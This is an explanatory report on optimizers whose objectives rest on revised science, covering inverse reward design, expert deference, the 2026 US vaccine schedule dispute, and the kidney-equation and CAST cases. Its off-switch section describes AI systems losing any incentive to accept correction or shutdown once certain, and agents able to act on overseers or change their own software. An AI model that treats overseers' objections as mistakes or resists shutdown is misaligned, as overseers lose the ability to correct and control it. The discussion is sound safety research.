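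The guarantee also weakens with repetition. If every flight had one such route among its 1,000, a planner choosing at random from the top 5 percent would have an 87 percent chance of picking at least one over 100 flights. If the theory is wrong about all contrails, choosing at random among the top routes doesn't correct the error, and the guarantee only limits the harm relative to what dispatchers would have caused.

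Cross and colleagues recommend research on quantilizers, partly because they might be easier to redirect when someone discovers a mistake. Language model developers commonly use a different limit, penalizing the model for moving too far from its original behavior. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that this penalty can fail when extreme errors in the score are common enough. A system can stay close to its original behavior on average while slightly favoring rare actions with hugely inflated scores.

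A flight planner may not need either method. Capping extra fuel or altitude changes also limits optimization and is easier to explain to a dispatcher than a random choice.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a system should treat its written objective as evidence about what the designer wanted. Their example is a robot that has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer never considered that the robot might come across lava. The method works as follows:

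1. The designer writes a reward that produces good behavior in a training environment with dirt, grass and targets.
2. The robot considers many rewards the designer might have intended, including some that penalize lava, some that ignore it and some that favor it.
3. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward. A candidate becomes more probable if that behavior scores well under it compared with the alternatives.
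4. The training environment had no lava, so this comparison provides no information about lava. Candidates that differ only in how they treat lava remain as plausible as they were before.
5. In a new environment, the robot plans a path that does acceptably well under all the plausible candidates, so it goes around the lava.

The third step uses Bayes' rule:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) ÷ Z(w)

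Here w is a candidate's list of weights, φ describes the robot's average behavior under the written reward in training, such as how much grass it crosses, and β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) keeps a candidate from gaining probability just because it gives every behavior a high score.

The robot needs to be cautious as well as uncertain about its objective. Suppose crossing the lava saves 3 points of travel time, and the intended weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. Crossing would score −7, 3 or 13, for an average of +3, so a robot that maximized expected value would drive into the lava. Going around scores 0 in every case, so a robot that chose the route with the best worst-case score would go around.

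In simulated grid worlds, the method did much better than following the written reward literally. The robot avoided lava even when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. In another test, some squares looked like grass to one sensor and like a target to another, and the robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on.

In 2019, Sören Mindermann and colleagues developed a version that selects the questions likely to be most informative and has a person answer them by comparing possible rewards. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extended this to features that first appear after training. The system collects the environments it encounters into batches, and a person picks the reward that works best in each one. Until it has learned enough, the system plans cautiously, either by using the worst plausible reward or by subtracting a penalty from the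 average when the plausible rewards disagree. It learned faster and more accurately than earlier versions, but Liampas, too, tested it only in small grid worlds.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) replaces the single objective with many separate requirements, each with its own test cases and acceptable level of error. A self-driving car, for example, would have to avoid rare hazards as well as imitate human drivers. Once it imitated them well enough, further improvement in imitation wouldn't count, so the car couldn't use it to make up for failing to avoid hazards.

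Developers then test the system on requirements they left out of training. The paper's simplest method estimates how much higher the average violation penalty is on requirements in general than on the training ones. It needs about 3,500 new requirements to estimate this to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, and few designers could write that many by hand. The new requirements must also come from the same source as the training ones, so if everyone who writes them accepts the same mistaken theory, the system can pass every test and still be wrong.

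### Uncertainty about the science

Inverse reward design infers what a designer wants, and the designer is the best source of information about that. For a disputed scientific figure, such as the contrail planner's 0.42, the system would instead need new measurements or several competing estimates from the literature.

The contrail that the American Airlines trial's planner scored at 10 tonnes counts for between 5 and 14 tonnes, depending on which of the four published factors the planner uses. If the detour adds 2 tonnes of CO2, it has a net benefit under all four factors. If it adds 6 tonnes, it still has a net benefit under the three higher factors, but a net loss of 1 tonne under the lowest. A planner that avoided actions with a benefit under some factors and a loss under others would make the shorter detour and skip the longer one.

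However, skipping the longer detour may be a mistake. The robot loses only a little time by going around the lava, but a planner that stays on course lets the contrail form. If avoiding disagreement means doing nothing, the designer should check how much harm inaction would cause under each scientific account.

As in inverse reward design, an estimate is most reliable in the conditions where people developed it. The satellite estimate of contrail warming comes from the Americas, so a planner that uses it over Asia is in a similar position to the robot facing lava. The planner should use a wider range of values there until local data are available.

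### When a system has no further reason to accept correction

Uncertainty can also give a system a reason to let people overrule it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this in 2017 as the *off-switch game*, in which a robot can act immediately or first let a person decide whether to switch it off.

The contrail planner's incentive to let an overseer veto a detour equals the value of the information in the veto. In the rerouting example, this value is 0.2 units if the overseer is always right and zero if the overseer is right only 80 percent of the time. As the planner becomes more certain that the contrail is strong, the value of even a perfect overseer's veto falls toward zero.

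Once a system has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it gains nothing by deferring to them and will treat their further objections as mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the problem of *fully updated deference*. It is harmless if the system has learned the truth, but if the truth was never among its hypotheses, the system can become just as confident in a wrong one.

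If the planner considers only two accounts, under which the detour is worth +2 or +0.5, it has no reason to accept a veto, because rerouting has positive value under both. If the contrail would actually have cooled the climate, the overseer would be right to object, but the objection would not change the planner's calculation. Ryan Carey gave similar examples in 2018, in which programmers' mistakes about the possible rewards removed a system's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

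One reply is to include so many hypotheses that the truth is almost certainly among them. Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the off-switch paper, has argued that a machine should not rule out any preferences that people might have. Covering every possibility is harder for scientific theories, because nobody can list the ones scientists haven't thought of. A designer can reserve some probability for all the listed theories being wrong, but then has to decide how the system should act if they are.

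A more practical reply is to keep the power to stop the system separate from its objective. In the American Airlines trial, dispatchers chose which flight plan to release, and the planner could take no action to influence their choice, however confident it was about contrails. The objection matters more for AI agents that can act on their overseers or change their own software. Neth notes that people can switch off a failing AI system only if it lets them. Uncertainty about the objective is still useful for such agents, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard.

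### When science abandons the objective's terms

New science can also replace the concepts used to define the objective. Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in 2011. An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, so if the agent adopts a better model without those things, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning.

De Blanc proposed translating between the agent's old and new models. The agent looks for a way to match states in the new model with states in the old one, so that both models make nearly the same predictions. It then gives each new state the value of the old states it matches.

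Translation is fairly easy when a new quantity closely corresponds to an old one. When climate scientists switched from radiative forcing to effective radiative forcing, a designer could convert contrail figures with a ratio such as 0.42. Translation is harder when one thing turns out to be two, as happened with African elephants. Until 2021, the International Union for Conservation of Nature assessed them as a single Vulnerable species. It then listed the savanna elephant as Endangered and the forest elephant as Critically Endangered. Under the risk weights in the conservation planner CAPTAIN, their combined weight would rise from 16 to 96. The increase would come partly from new evidence of decline and partly from counting two species instead of one.

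De Blanc's method can't determine whether a species' members should count for more when scientists split it into several species. Old and new models might predict elephant numbers equally well and still lead conservation planners to different priorities. People have to decide this, so when several reasonable translations of the objective lead to different actions, the system should stop and ask them.

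Another approach is to define the objective in terms that are likely to remain usable when the theory changes. Contrail length, for example, will probably mean the same thing after climate scientists revise their estimates of warming. But a planner that only minimized length would treat a contrail that cools the climate the same as one that warms it. The designer could instead record the purpose of each term, so that whoever updates the software knows what any replacement has to measure.

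Today's flight and conservation planners don't replace their own concepts. They are more likely to keep optimizing a quantity after scientists have abandoned it, until someone changes the code.

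## Deferring to expert consensus that changes

If an optimizer takes disputed figures from experts and follows their updates, it is less likely to keep optimizing for a quantity that has been abandoned. The designer then has to decide which experts to follow, and what the system should do when they change their minds, disagree or come under political pressure.

### What it means to defer

Philosophers usually state deference as a rule about conditional probability. If H is a hypothesis and x is the probability an expert gives it, then

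P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x

If a weather service gives a 70 percent chance of humid air along a route, a flight planner that defers to the service uses 70 percent, whatever its own estimate was.

The rule is reasonable when the expert has all of your evidence and interprets it at least as well as you do. But you may know something the expert doesn't, such as a pilot's report of dry air on that route a few minutes ago. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2007 that you should then adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning what you know. The planner would add the pilot's report to the service's forecasting model and use the new result.

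Experts who doubt themselves cause a deeper problem. Suppose a panel's probabilities are the ones the evidence best supports, but the panel is only 80 percent sure of this. Someone who assumes the panel's probabilities are the best supported and defers to the panel on every question must also be only 80 percent sure that they are. But the assumption requires 100 percent certainty, so the rule of deferring on every question contradicts itself. In 2013 Elga proposed adopting the opinion the panel would have if it learned that its probabilities were the best supported.

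*Deference Done Better* (2021), by Kevin Dorst, Benjamin Levinstein and colleagues, objects that this version is too weak, because it lets people defer to someone whose opinions they expect to be worse than their own. Dorst and colleagues propose a condition between the two, called Total Trust. For any quantity X and any number t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

If you learn that the expert is at least 70 percent sure of something, you should be at least 70 percent sure as well. Following this rule is provably equivalent to preferring to base any decision on the expert's opinions instead of your own. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours.

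A designer can use this result as a test by asking, for each figure, whether they would let a given body make every decision that depends on it. Climate scientists may deserve this trust on the efficacy of contrails but not on the time horizon, which is a value choice.

### When a consensus is likely to move

If you trust the consensus experts will reach later, your estimate today should be the average of the estimates they might reach, weighted by their probability. Suppose the next major assessment of aviation has a 50 percent chance of keeping the factor of 0.42 that the American Airlines trial used, a 30 percent chance of lowering it to 0.30 and a 20 percent chance of lowering it to 0.21. The weighted average is 0.34. A designer who believes this but keeps 0.42 in the planner until the assessment comes out is using a figure they already think is too high. With 0.34, the contrail that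 the trial's planner scored at 10 tonnes would count as about 8 tonnes.

Expecting experts to revise the figure does not by itself justify changing it. If they are as likely to raise it as to lower it by the same amount, its expected value stays the same, and the designer should keep the figure and just test a wider range of values.

A published consensus can lag behind the evidence because a panel meets only every few years. Researchers may also hesitate to stray far from an accepted figure. In 1974, the physicist Richard Feynman gave the example of Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, which was slightly too low. Later results rose gradually instead of moving straight to the right value. Feynman thought this happened because physicists looked harder for mistakes when their results were well above Millikan's.

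The adjustment is right only if the consensus will move because of new evidence. If a government is about to replace a panel's members with people who favor a certain answer, the panel's next conclusion is easy to predict, but the prediction is not evidence about the science.

### Four ways to build deference into a system

A designer can hard-code one edition of a guideline or assessment. This makes the system easy to test, because it behaves the same way every day, but the system will keep using that edition after the publisher has corrected it.

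A system that follows the latest edition automatically adopts its mistakes as well as its corrections. Anyone who controls the publication therefore also controls what the system optimizes for.

The designer can combine the judgments of several expert bodies so that no single body can change the result. The system then needs a rule for handling disagreements, and the bodies may all rely on the same studies.

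Finally, the system can **follow a named procedure**, accepting a change only if it has gone through certain steps, such as a public review of the evidence followed by a vote. This fails if someone keeps the steps but replaces the people who carry them out, or if the procedure stops.

### Measuring and combining expert opinion

The simplest way to measure expert agreement is to count the papers that take each position. In 2013, John Cook and colleagues classified the abstracts of 11,944 papers on climate change. About two thirds took no position on what causes global warming, and 97 percent of the rest attributed it to people. Such a count can show that a basic question is settled, but an optimizer usually needs an estimate of a quantity, such as how much contrails warm the climate.

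The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales to describe uncertainty. It rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, depending on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Where it can give a probability, it uses fixed phrases. "Very likely" means at least 90 percent, "likely" means at least 66 percent, "about as likely as not" means 33 to 66 percent, and "unlikely" means at most 33 percent. In 2021 the IPCC estimated, with low confidence, that the effective forcing from contrails was 0.06 watts per square meter, with a range from 0.02 to 0.10.

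These phrases are ranges, so software can compare the range with the break-even probability, and shouldn't convert "likely" to 0.66. In the rerouting example, the detour is worthwhile if the chance of a strong contrail is above 20 percent. "About as likely as not" would therefore justify it, but "unlikely" would leave the decision open because its range extends both below and above 20 percent. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers tended to interpret the phrases as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended.

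*Structured expert judgment* obtains numbers from experts directly. In a method developed by Roger Cooke, experts first give ranges for quantities that the analysts already know. Experts get more weight on the questions nobody can answer yet if their ranges are narrow and contain the right answer about as often as they should. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used the method in 2019 with 22 ice-sheet specialists, and concluded that with high emissions, a sea-level rise of more than two meters by 2100 was unlikely but possible. The method needs test questions similar to the real one, and these would be hard to find for contrail efficacy because nobody has measured the efficacy of a comparable effect.

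The analyst then has to combine the experts' answers, and the right way to do this depends on how much evidence the experts share, which the analyst can't tell from the answers alone. Suppose two experts each start out thinking that a contrail is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each then concludes that it is strong with a probability of 80 percent. Averaging their answers gives 80 percent, which is about right if they used the same satellite data, since the second expert adds little. But if they used independent data, each set favors a strong contrail by 4 to 1, so together they favor it by 16 to 1, a probability of 94 percent.

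### The vaccine split of January 2026

In the United States, a dispute over childhood vaccines strained all of these designs. Since 1995, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has published a yearly schedule of recommended vaccines. Until 2026, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, led the updates by reviewing the evidence in public and voting. The CDC director then decided whether to adopt the result.

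In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the committee and appointed new ones, who then weakened the recommendations for COVID-19 and hepatitis B vaccines. In December, President Trump told health officials to compare the schedule with those of similar countries. On January 5, 2026, the acting CDC director approved a new schedule that federal officials had written without the committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026).

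The January 2025 schedule recommended vaccines against 18 diseases for all children, and the new one against 11. The other seven were hepatitis A, hepatitis B, meningococcal disease, rotavirus, influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, a respiratory virus. For these, the CDC now recommended vaccination only for children at high risk, or left the decision to families and their doctors. For RSV, only the label changed. History of Vaccines, an educational website, reports a cut from 17 to 11, probably because it leaves out COVID-19, whose recommendation had changed earlier.

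The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) published its own vaccine schedule covering all 18 diseases, and 12 medical organizations endorsed it. According to Healthbeat's *Anti-vaccine polices may be slowing, but the damage could be lasting* (2026), the AAP noted on its page that the CDC's version "is not currently endorsed by the AAP".

The officials gave three main reasons for the change. The United States recommended more childhood doses than comparable countries, public trust in health care had fallen, and manufacturers had too little incentive to study side effects. They argued that giving families more say could restore trust, and they called for more placebo-controlled trials. The Congressional Research Service found that their assessment contained little information on how common the diseases are in the United States and almost none on the U.S. health care system. Countries can reach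 different conclusions from similar facts. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had similar rates of rotavirus disease before the vaccine, but they don't all make the same recommendation.

A recommendation combines a scientific estimate with value judgments, such as how much weight to give a family's choice or the cost to a health service. Two bodies could agree on how well the rotavirus vaccine works and still put it in different categories. A designer who defers to a vaccine schedule accepts its value judgments along with its scientific estimate, though they may have meant to accept only the estimate.

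### What each design would have done

Suppose a clinic's software reminds parents about vaccinations, with the objective of raising the share of children who have had every vaccine recommended for all children of their age. The table shows how many diseases the reminders would have covered.

| Design | January 5 to March 16, 2026 | After the court order of March 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the January 2025 edition | 18 | 18 |
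| Latest CDC edition | 11 | The CDC's May 2025 schedule |
| CDC or AAP, with either one enough | 18 | 18 |
| CDC and AAP, with both required | 11 | The CDC's May 2025 schedule |
| Only changes that ACIP voted for and the CDC adopted | 16 | The CDC's May 2025 schedule |

The fixed edition would have kept all 18 diseases, but only because it is never updated. It would also have stayed the same if a new study had shown that one of the vaccines was unsafe.

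Software that followed the latest edition of the vaccine schedule would have stopped sending reminders for seven diseases in the middle of the flu season. Its score would have gone up, because a child who lacked only a flu shot would now have counted as fully vaccinated. When a court suspended the new schedule ten weeks later, the software would have restored the old one only if someone had written it to check for court orders as well as new editions. Even then, it would have been too late for some children, because infants are supposed to start the rotavirus vaccine before they are 15 weeks old. A baby due for the first dose at 8 weeks on January 5 was 18 weeks old when the court ruled.

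When two bodies disagree, neither has a majority, so the designer's rule for disagreements determines the result. Accepting vaccines that either body recommends covers 18 diseases, while requiring both to recommend them covers 11. Counting the 12 endorsements as extra votes would give 13 to 1, which overstates the evidence because the 12 organizations endorsed a single document. If n opinions have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them is as informative as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 13 opinions and a correlation of 0.8, that is only 1.2. The majority may well be right, but the number of endorsements is little help in judging how likely that is.

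The named procedure would have rejected the changes that officials made on their own but accepted the two that the new committee had voted for, on COVID-19 and hepatitis B, leaving 16 diseases. A stricter version could also require the committee to be qualified and balanced, as federal law does, but the software could hardly have judged that by itself. According to History of Vaccines, the judge who assessed the committee found that only about six of the 15 new members had meaningful experience with vaccines.

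After March the procedure failed in a different way, because the committee stopped meeting. In September, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) described a newly approved flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults, but the CDC's recommendations had stalled. Software that relied on a committee vote would have had no guidance on it to show patients.

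Professional societies have filled part of the gap, but they may not be able to do so for long. According to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), Jason Goldman, the immediate past president of the American College of Physicians, called their guidance a "Band-Aid" and said the societies lack the resources to replace a working committee.

### The legal and official position

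The January schedule remains suspended, and the Trump administration chose not to appeal that part of the ruling. In *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, Raymond (2026) reported from the October 6 appeal hearing, which concerned only the 13 committee members whom the judge had blocked. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, the government's lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), had argued that one judge "has frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At the hearing, Chief Judge David Barron said the order didn't explain why blocking the appointees was justified. A lawyer for the medical groups that brought the case replied that the block protects public health.

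The White House still supports the shorter schedule. An executive order of May 29 called the officials' assessment a "guiding resource" for the government and directed the CDC and the committee to update the schedule as far as the law allows. Another order, on August 10, called for cutting the schedule from 17 diseases to 11, according to CSPI's *The Straight Shot in your inbox*. It also directed a task force under Kennedy to draw up recommendations for the president, according to Georgetown CCF's *New Executive Order Undermines Child Health* (2026). Erica Schwartz, who became CDC director three days after that order, had promised the Senate "unwavering scientific integrity". It was an open question how she would handle the order, according to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026).

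In November the health department was still accepting nominations for new committee members, with a December 31 deadline, as IDSA Reporter noted. In a separate case, a federal judge in California has allowed a group of states to challenge the cuts, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

The clinic's software therefore can't simply look up "the official position". The schedule in force is the one from May 2025, the president has issued orders favoring a shorter one, and some states have adopted the schedules of medical societies. Which schedule the software should use also depends on what the software is for. Many laws on insurance coverage, and on which vaccines pharmacists may give, refer to the CDC or its committee. A billing program has to follow those laws even if its designer thinks the AAP gives better medical advice.

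### How AI models handle outdated and retracted science

A language model that answers from memory behaves much like a system tied to one edition of a guideline, because its information about the guideline dates from its training. If it can search the web, it behaves more like a system that follows the latest edition. A developer may end up with a mixture of the two without having chosen either.

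In *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), Juraj Vladika, Mahdi Dhaini and Florian Matthes tested whether language models keep up with changes in medical consensus. They turned systematic reviews of medical research into 16,501 questions and identified 512 for which the consensus had changed. All eight models relied on outdated knowledge. Training data usually contains many documents that repeat the old conclusion and only a few that give the new one, so a recent training date doesn't guarantee a current answer.

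Retracted papers cause similar trouble. Mike Thelwall and colleagues (2025) collected 217 high-profile papers that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge the quality of each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores. The researchers then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It answered yes or nearly yes about two thirds of the time.

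In another 2025 study, Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT's larger GPT-4o model questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three.

OpenAI released both of these models in 2024, so the numbers probably don't describe current systems, which are far more capable and often search before answering. Searching helps only if the model finds the retraction notice along with the paper, and copies of a paper can stay online without one. A planning program is at greater risk than a chatbot because it doesn't look up a figure's source again once the figure is in its code. Central banks, for instance, had already built a study of climate damages into their scenarios when *Nature* retracted it in December 2025. A designer can reduce this risk by storing the source of every figure and regularly checking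 those sources against a database of retractions.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution describes how its Claude models should think and behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly. Anthropic is more conservative about Claude's actions, and asks it to keep a strong default toward conventional, expected behavior.

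OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, puts more weight on sources. Under the 2025 version, the assistant should rely on widely accepted definitions and evidence-based approaches. On questions with several perspectives, the assistant should describe the significant views, especially those supported by reliable sources, and explain how much support each has.

Neither document ranks the CDC against the AAP. Anthropic's rule would require Claude to judge whether the evidence on rotavirus, for example, had changed by January 2026. OpenAI's would require ChatGPT to judge which body was a reliable source, and someone who weighed the same evidence might well reach the same answer. In practice, both models would probably report the disagreement. That would answer a parent's question well, but reminder software still has to either send the reminder or not.

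### Institutions or the system's own judgment

People who favor deferring to institutions point out that an institution's decisions are predictable and that someone is accountable for them. ACIP met in public and published its reasons. When Kennedy replaced its members, medical groups could sue, because federal law requires such a committee to be balanced. Nobody could bring a similar case over a model whose answers about a vaccine had changed without notice after an update. Because millions of people may use the same model, a single mistake could reach all of them.

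The case for letting a system weigh the evidence is that a government, an industry or a campaign can take control of an institution's conclusions. The committee's recommendations changed within months of a change in its membership, which is hard to explain by new research alone. A system that had read the underlying trials could at least have pointed that out.

However, the two sides of the vaccine dispute disagree about which committee was captured. When Kennedy dismissed the old committee's 17 members, he accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest. A system that stops deferring when it detects capture would first have to decide which side was right. The system could also be captured, either by the company that trains it or by a government that pressures the company.

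Whether an AI system should defer to an institution or follow its own judgment depends on how often each is wrong. Suppose the institution is wrong on 3 percent of yes-or-no questions and the system on 5 percent, and their errors are independent. They disagree on about 8 percent of questions, and the institution is right in 63 percent of those cases, so the system should defer. If the institution is captured and its error rate rises to 20 percent, it is right in only 17 percent of disagreements, and the system should follow its own judgment.

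Developers often measure a system's accuracy by comparing its answers with the institution's, a method that counts every disagreement as the system's error. An independent check needs results that neither the system nor the institution controls, such as later trials or disease rates, and these can take years. Until then, other people can examine how the system reached its conclusion if it publishes its searches, the studies it included and its reasons. The Vaccine Integrity Project, an outside group that reviews vaccine evidence, already publishes its search protocols for this purpose, according to IDSA Reporter.

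A system that acts automatically should probably follow a named body by default and use its own reading of the evidence only to raise an alarm. If the body skips its usual procedure, or other respected bodies reject its conclusion, the system keeps using the previous edition of the guidance and asks a person to review the change. Under this rule, the clinic's software would have kept sending its reminders in January 2026 and flagged the seven diseases to a doctor.

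Keeping the old edition can also do harm. In July 1999 the CDC told doctors to stop giving an early rotavirus vaccine after 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants, but the committee did not withdraw its recommendation until October. Software that waited for the vote would have kept recommending the vaccine for three months. The designer could let an urgent safety warning take effect immediately, but only if it identifies a specific harm. The 1999 warning would have met that condition, but the January 2026 changes probably would not, because the officials' safety argument, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, was mostly about gaps in the research.

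## Cases of optimization toward targets later discredited or revised

The vaccine committee took three months to withdraw its rotavirus recommendation in 1999, and other institutions have taken much longer to give up a target. American transplant programs used a formula that raised Black patients' estimated kidney function. The national transplant network did not ban it until 14 years after researchers published evidence against it.

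Six cases are well enough documented to compare. Four involve formulas or institutions: the kidney formula, a group of heart drugs, climate scenarios for central banks, and the standard method of comparing greenhouse gases. Trained AI appears only in emotion recognition and in some of the tutoring software that adapts to students' "learning styles". The targets also differ in how badly they failed. The heart drugs killed people, while the greenhouse gas method is still in use and may be a good choice.

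### Kidney function and the transplant list

The United States has too few donated kidneys, so a national formula ranks patients, largely by how long they have waited. For patients not yet on dialysis, waiting time starts to count when their *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, falls to 20 milliliters per minute. The formula is the optimizer, and estimated GFR is the proxy for how badly the kidneys are failing.

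Measuring GFR directly takes an injection and several timed urine samples, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. At the creatinine levels seen in kidney disease, the most widely used equation, from 2009, is

GFR = 141 × (S ÷ κ)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

Here S is the creatinine level, and κ is 61.9 for women and 79.6 for men. A 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 300 micromoles per liter gets an estimate of 18.6 if he isn't Black, so his waiting time can start. If he is Black, his estimate is 21.6, and at that age his waiting time can't start until his creatinine rises to about 319.

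Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, trace the multiplier to a 1999 equation. Its developers used data on 1,628 patients, 187 of them Black, and study staff had assigned each patient's race by skin color. The Black patients had higher creatinine than white patients with the same measured GFR. To explain this, the developers suggested that Black people have more muscle on average, citing studies with unrepresentative samples and poor measurements of muscle. They multiplied Black patients' estimates by about 1.21. The 2009 equation lowered this to 1.159, because measured GFR in its larger data set was 15.9 percent higher among Black people than among other people with the same creatinine, age and sex.

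The multiplier therefore described a real average in the data, but a 2008 study of 100 South Africans had already suggested that it didn't hold for other Black patients. The 1999 equation overestimated their GFR by a median of 13.1 with the multiplier and 1.9 without it. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration* (Umeukeje, Koonce and colleagues, 2022) found that dropping the multiplier reduced the 2009 equation's bias in 10 of 11 studies. The exception used the American data from which researchers had derived the equation, so the multiplier fit well. The reviewers also warn that creatinine equations tend to overestimate GFR in very sick patients, so removing the multiplier can make estimates for those patients more accurate by coincidence.

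The best evidence on American transplant candidates comes from *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021). Among 311 Black patients with poor kidney function, the 2009 equation overestimated measured GFR by an average of 3.1 with the multiplier and underestimated it by 1.7 without it. In a larger group of 1,616, estimated GFR fell below 20 during the study for 462 patients with the multiplier, and would have for 589 without it. Removing the multiplier would have shortened the median time to reach that point from 13.9 years to 12.0.

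Medical organizations began to reconsider the race multiplier in 2019. A task force of two kidney organizations compared 26 ways of estimating GFR and recommended a new equation without race in 2021. On July 27, 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned equations that include race (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*).

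The ban did not help patients whose waiting time had already started late. On January 5, 2023, a second rule required every kidney program to search its list for such patients by January 3, 2024, and request credit for the time they had lost. OPTN had first proposed making this voluntary, but changed it in the final rule, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022). A patient qualifies if an old test result gave an estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the multiplier. For instance, someone with an estimate of 22 in March 2019 would have had 19 without it, so their waiting time now starts in March 2019.

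A 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* examined the results. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates received credit between January 2023 and June 2025, and that the median credit was 1.7 years. That is large compared with the average wait of three to five years reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The credits total 51,061 years, an average of 2.4 years per person, so some patients must have received far more than the median.

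Transplants for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the rule took effect. The change for everyone else, 0.6 per 1,000, wasn't statistically significant. Rates in both groups then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 a month, so the later decline among Black candidates isn't evidence that the benefit was fading. The study compared rates before and after the rule, without random assignment, so something else that happened in early 2023 may explain part of the increase.

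The corrective rule missed many people. At one transplant center, only 109 of the 274 Black patients eligible for a review received credit, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Of the rest, 104 lacked the old laboratory results, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher quoted in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026), says that patients with better access to health care probably had more old test results to submit. The rule may therefore have been least helpful to patients who had received little care in the past.

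Early data don't show whether the credits save lives. In *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, Lyden, Miller and colleagues found no apparent difference in deaths between Black and other candidates after the rule took effect, but most of the credited patients were still waiting.

The multiplier is discredited as a biological fact about every Black patient, but that word is too strong for it as a statistical average. In American data, the replacement creatinine equation underestimates GFR in Black adults and overestimates it in others. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects that 5.51 million non-Black adults would no longer count as having kidney disease. Some doctors also worried that lower estimates would deny Black patients drugs such as metformin, a diabetes treatment, or lead to chemotherapy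 doses that were too small. If two groups differ in average GFR at the same creatinine level, no equation based on creatinine, age and sex alone can be right on average for both. The task force therefore had to make a value choice about who should bear the error, as well as a scientific judgment. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduces the error, and the task force recommended using it more widely.

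### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Cardiologists noticed that these patients were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs could suppress the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them and adjusted the dose until a portable heart monitor recorded fewer. The doctors were optimizing the number of extra beats as a proxy for the risk of death.

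The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), funded by the US government, began testing this practice in 1987. Each patient first tried a drug, and if it suppressed their extra beats, investigators randomly assigned them to continue it or take a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues published the full results for two of the drugs in 1991, after an average follow-up of 10 months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
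|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeats | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs had suppressed extra heartbeats in all of these patients, but they more than doubled the death rate. Extra beats were probably more a sign of a damaged heart than a cause of death, and the drugs could trigger fatal rhythms in damaged hearts. CAST is the clearest of the six cases because it assigned treatment at random.

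A doctor could hardly have discovered alone that the treatment increased deaths. At these rates, one in 12 treated patients would die within 10 months, compared with one in 29 untreated patients. A doctor who lost one patient in 12 would have blamed the heart disease, especially since the patient's last recording had looked better.

There had been earlier warnings about antiarrhythmic drugs. In 1983 Curt Furberg reviewed trials of these drugs after heart attacks and found no evidence that they saved lives. In a small British trial in 1980, nine patients on the antiarrhythmic lorcainide had died, compared with one on placebo. The company dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the researchers didn't publish their results until 1993, when they wrote that the trial might have given an early warning.

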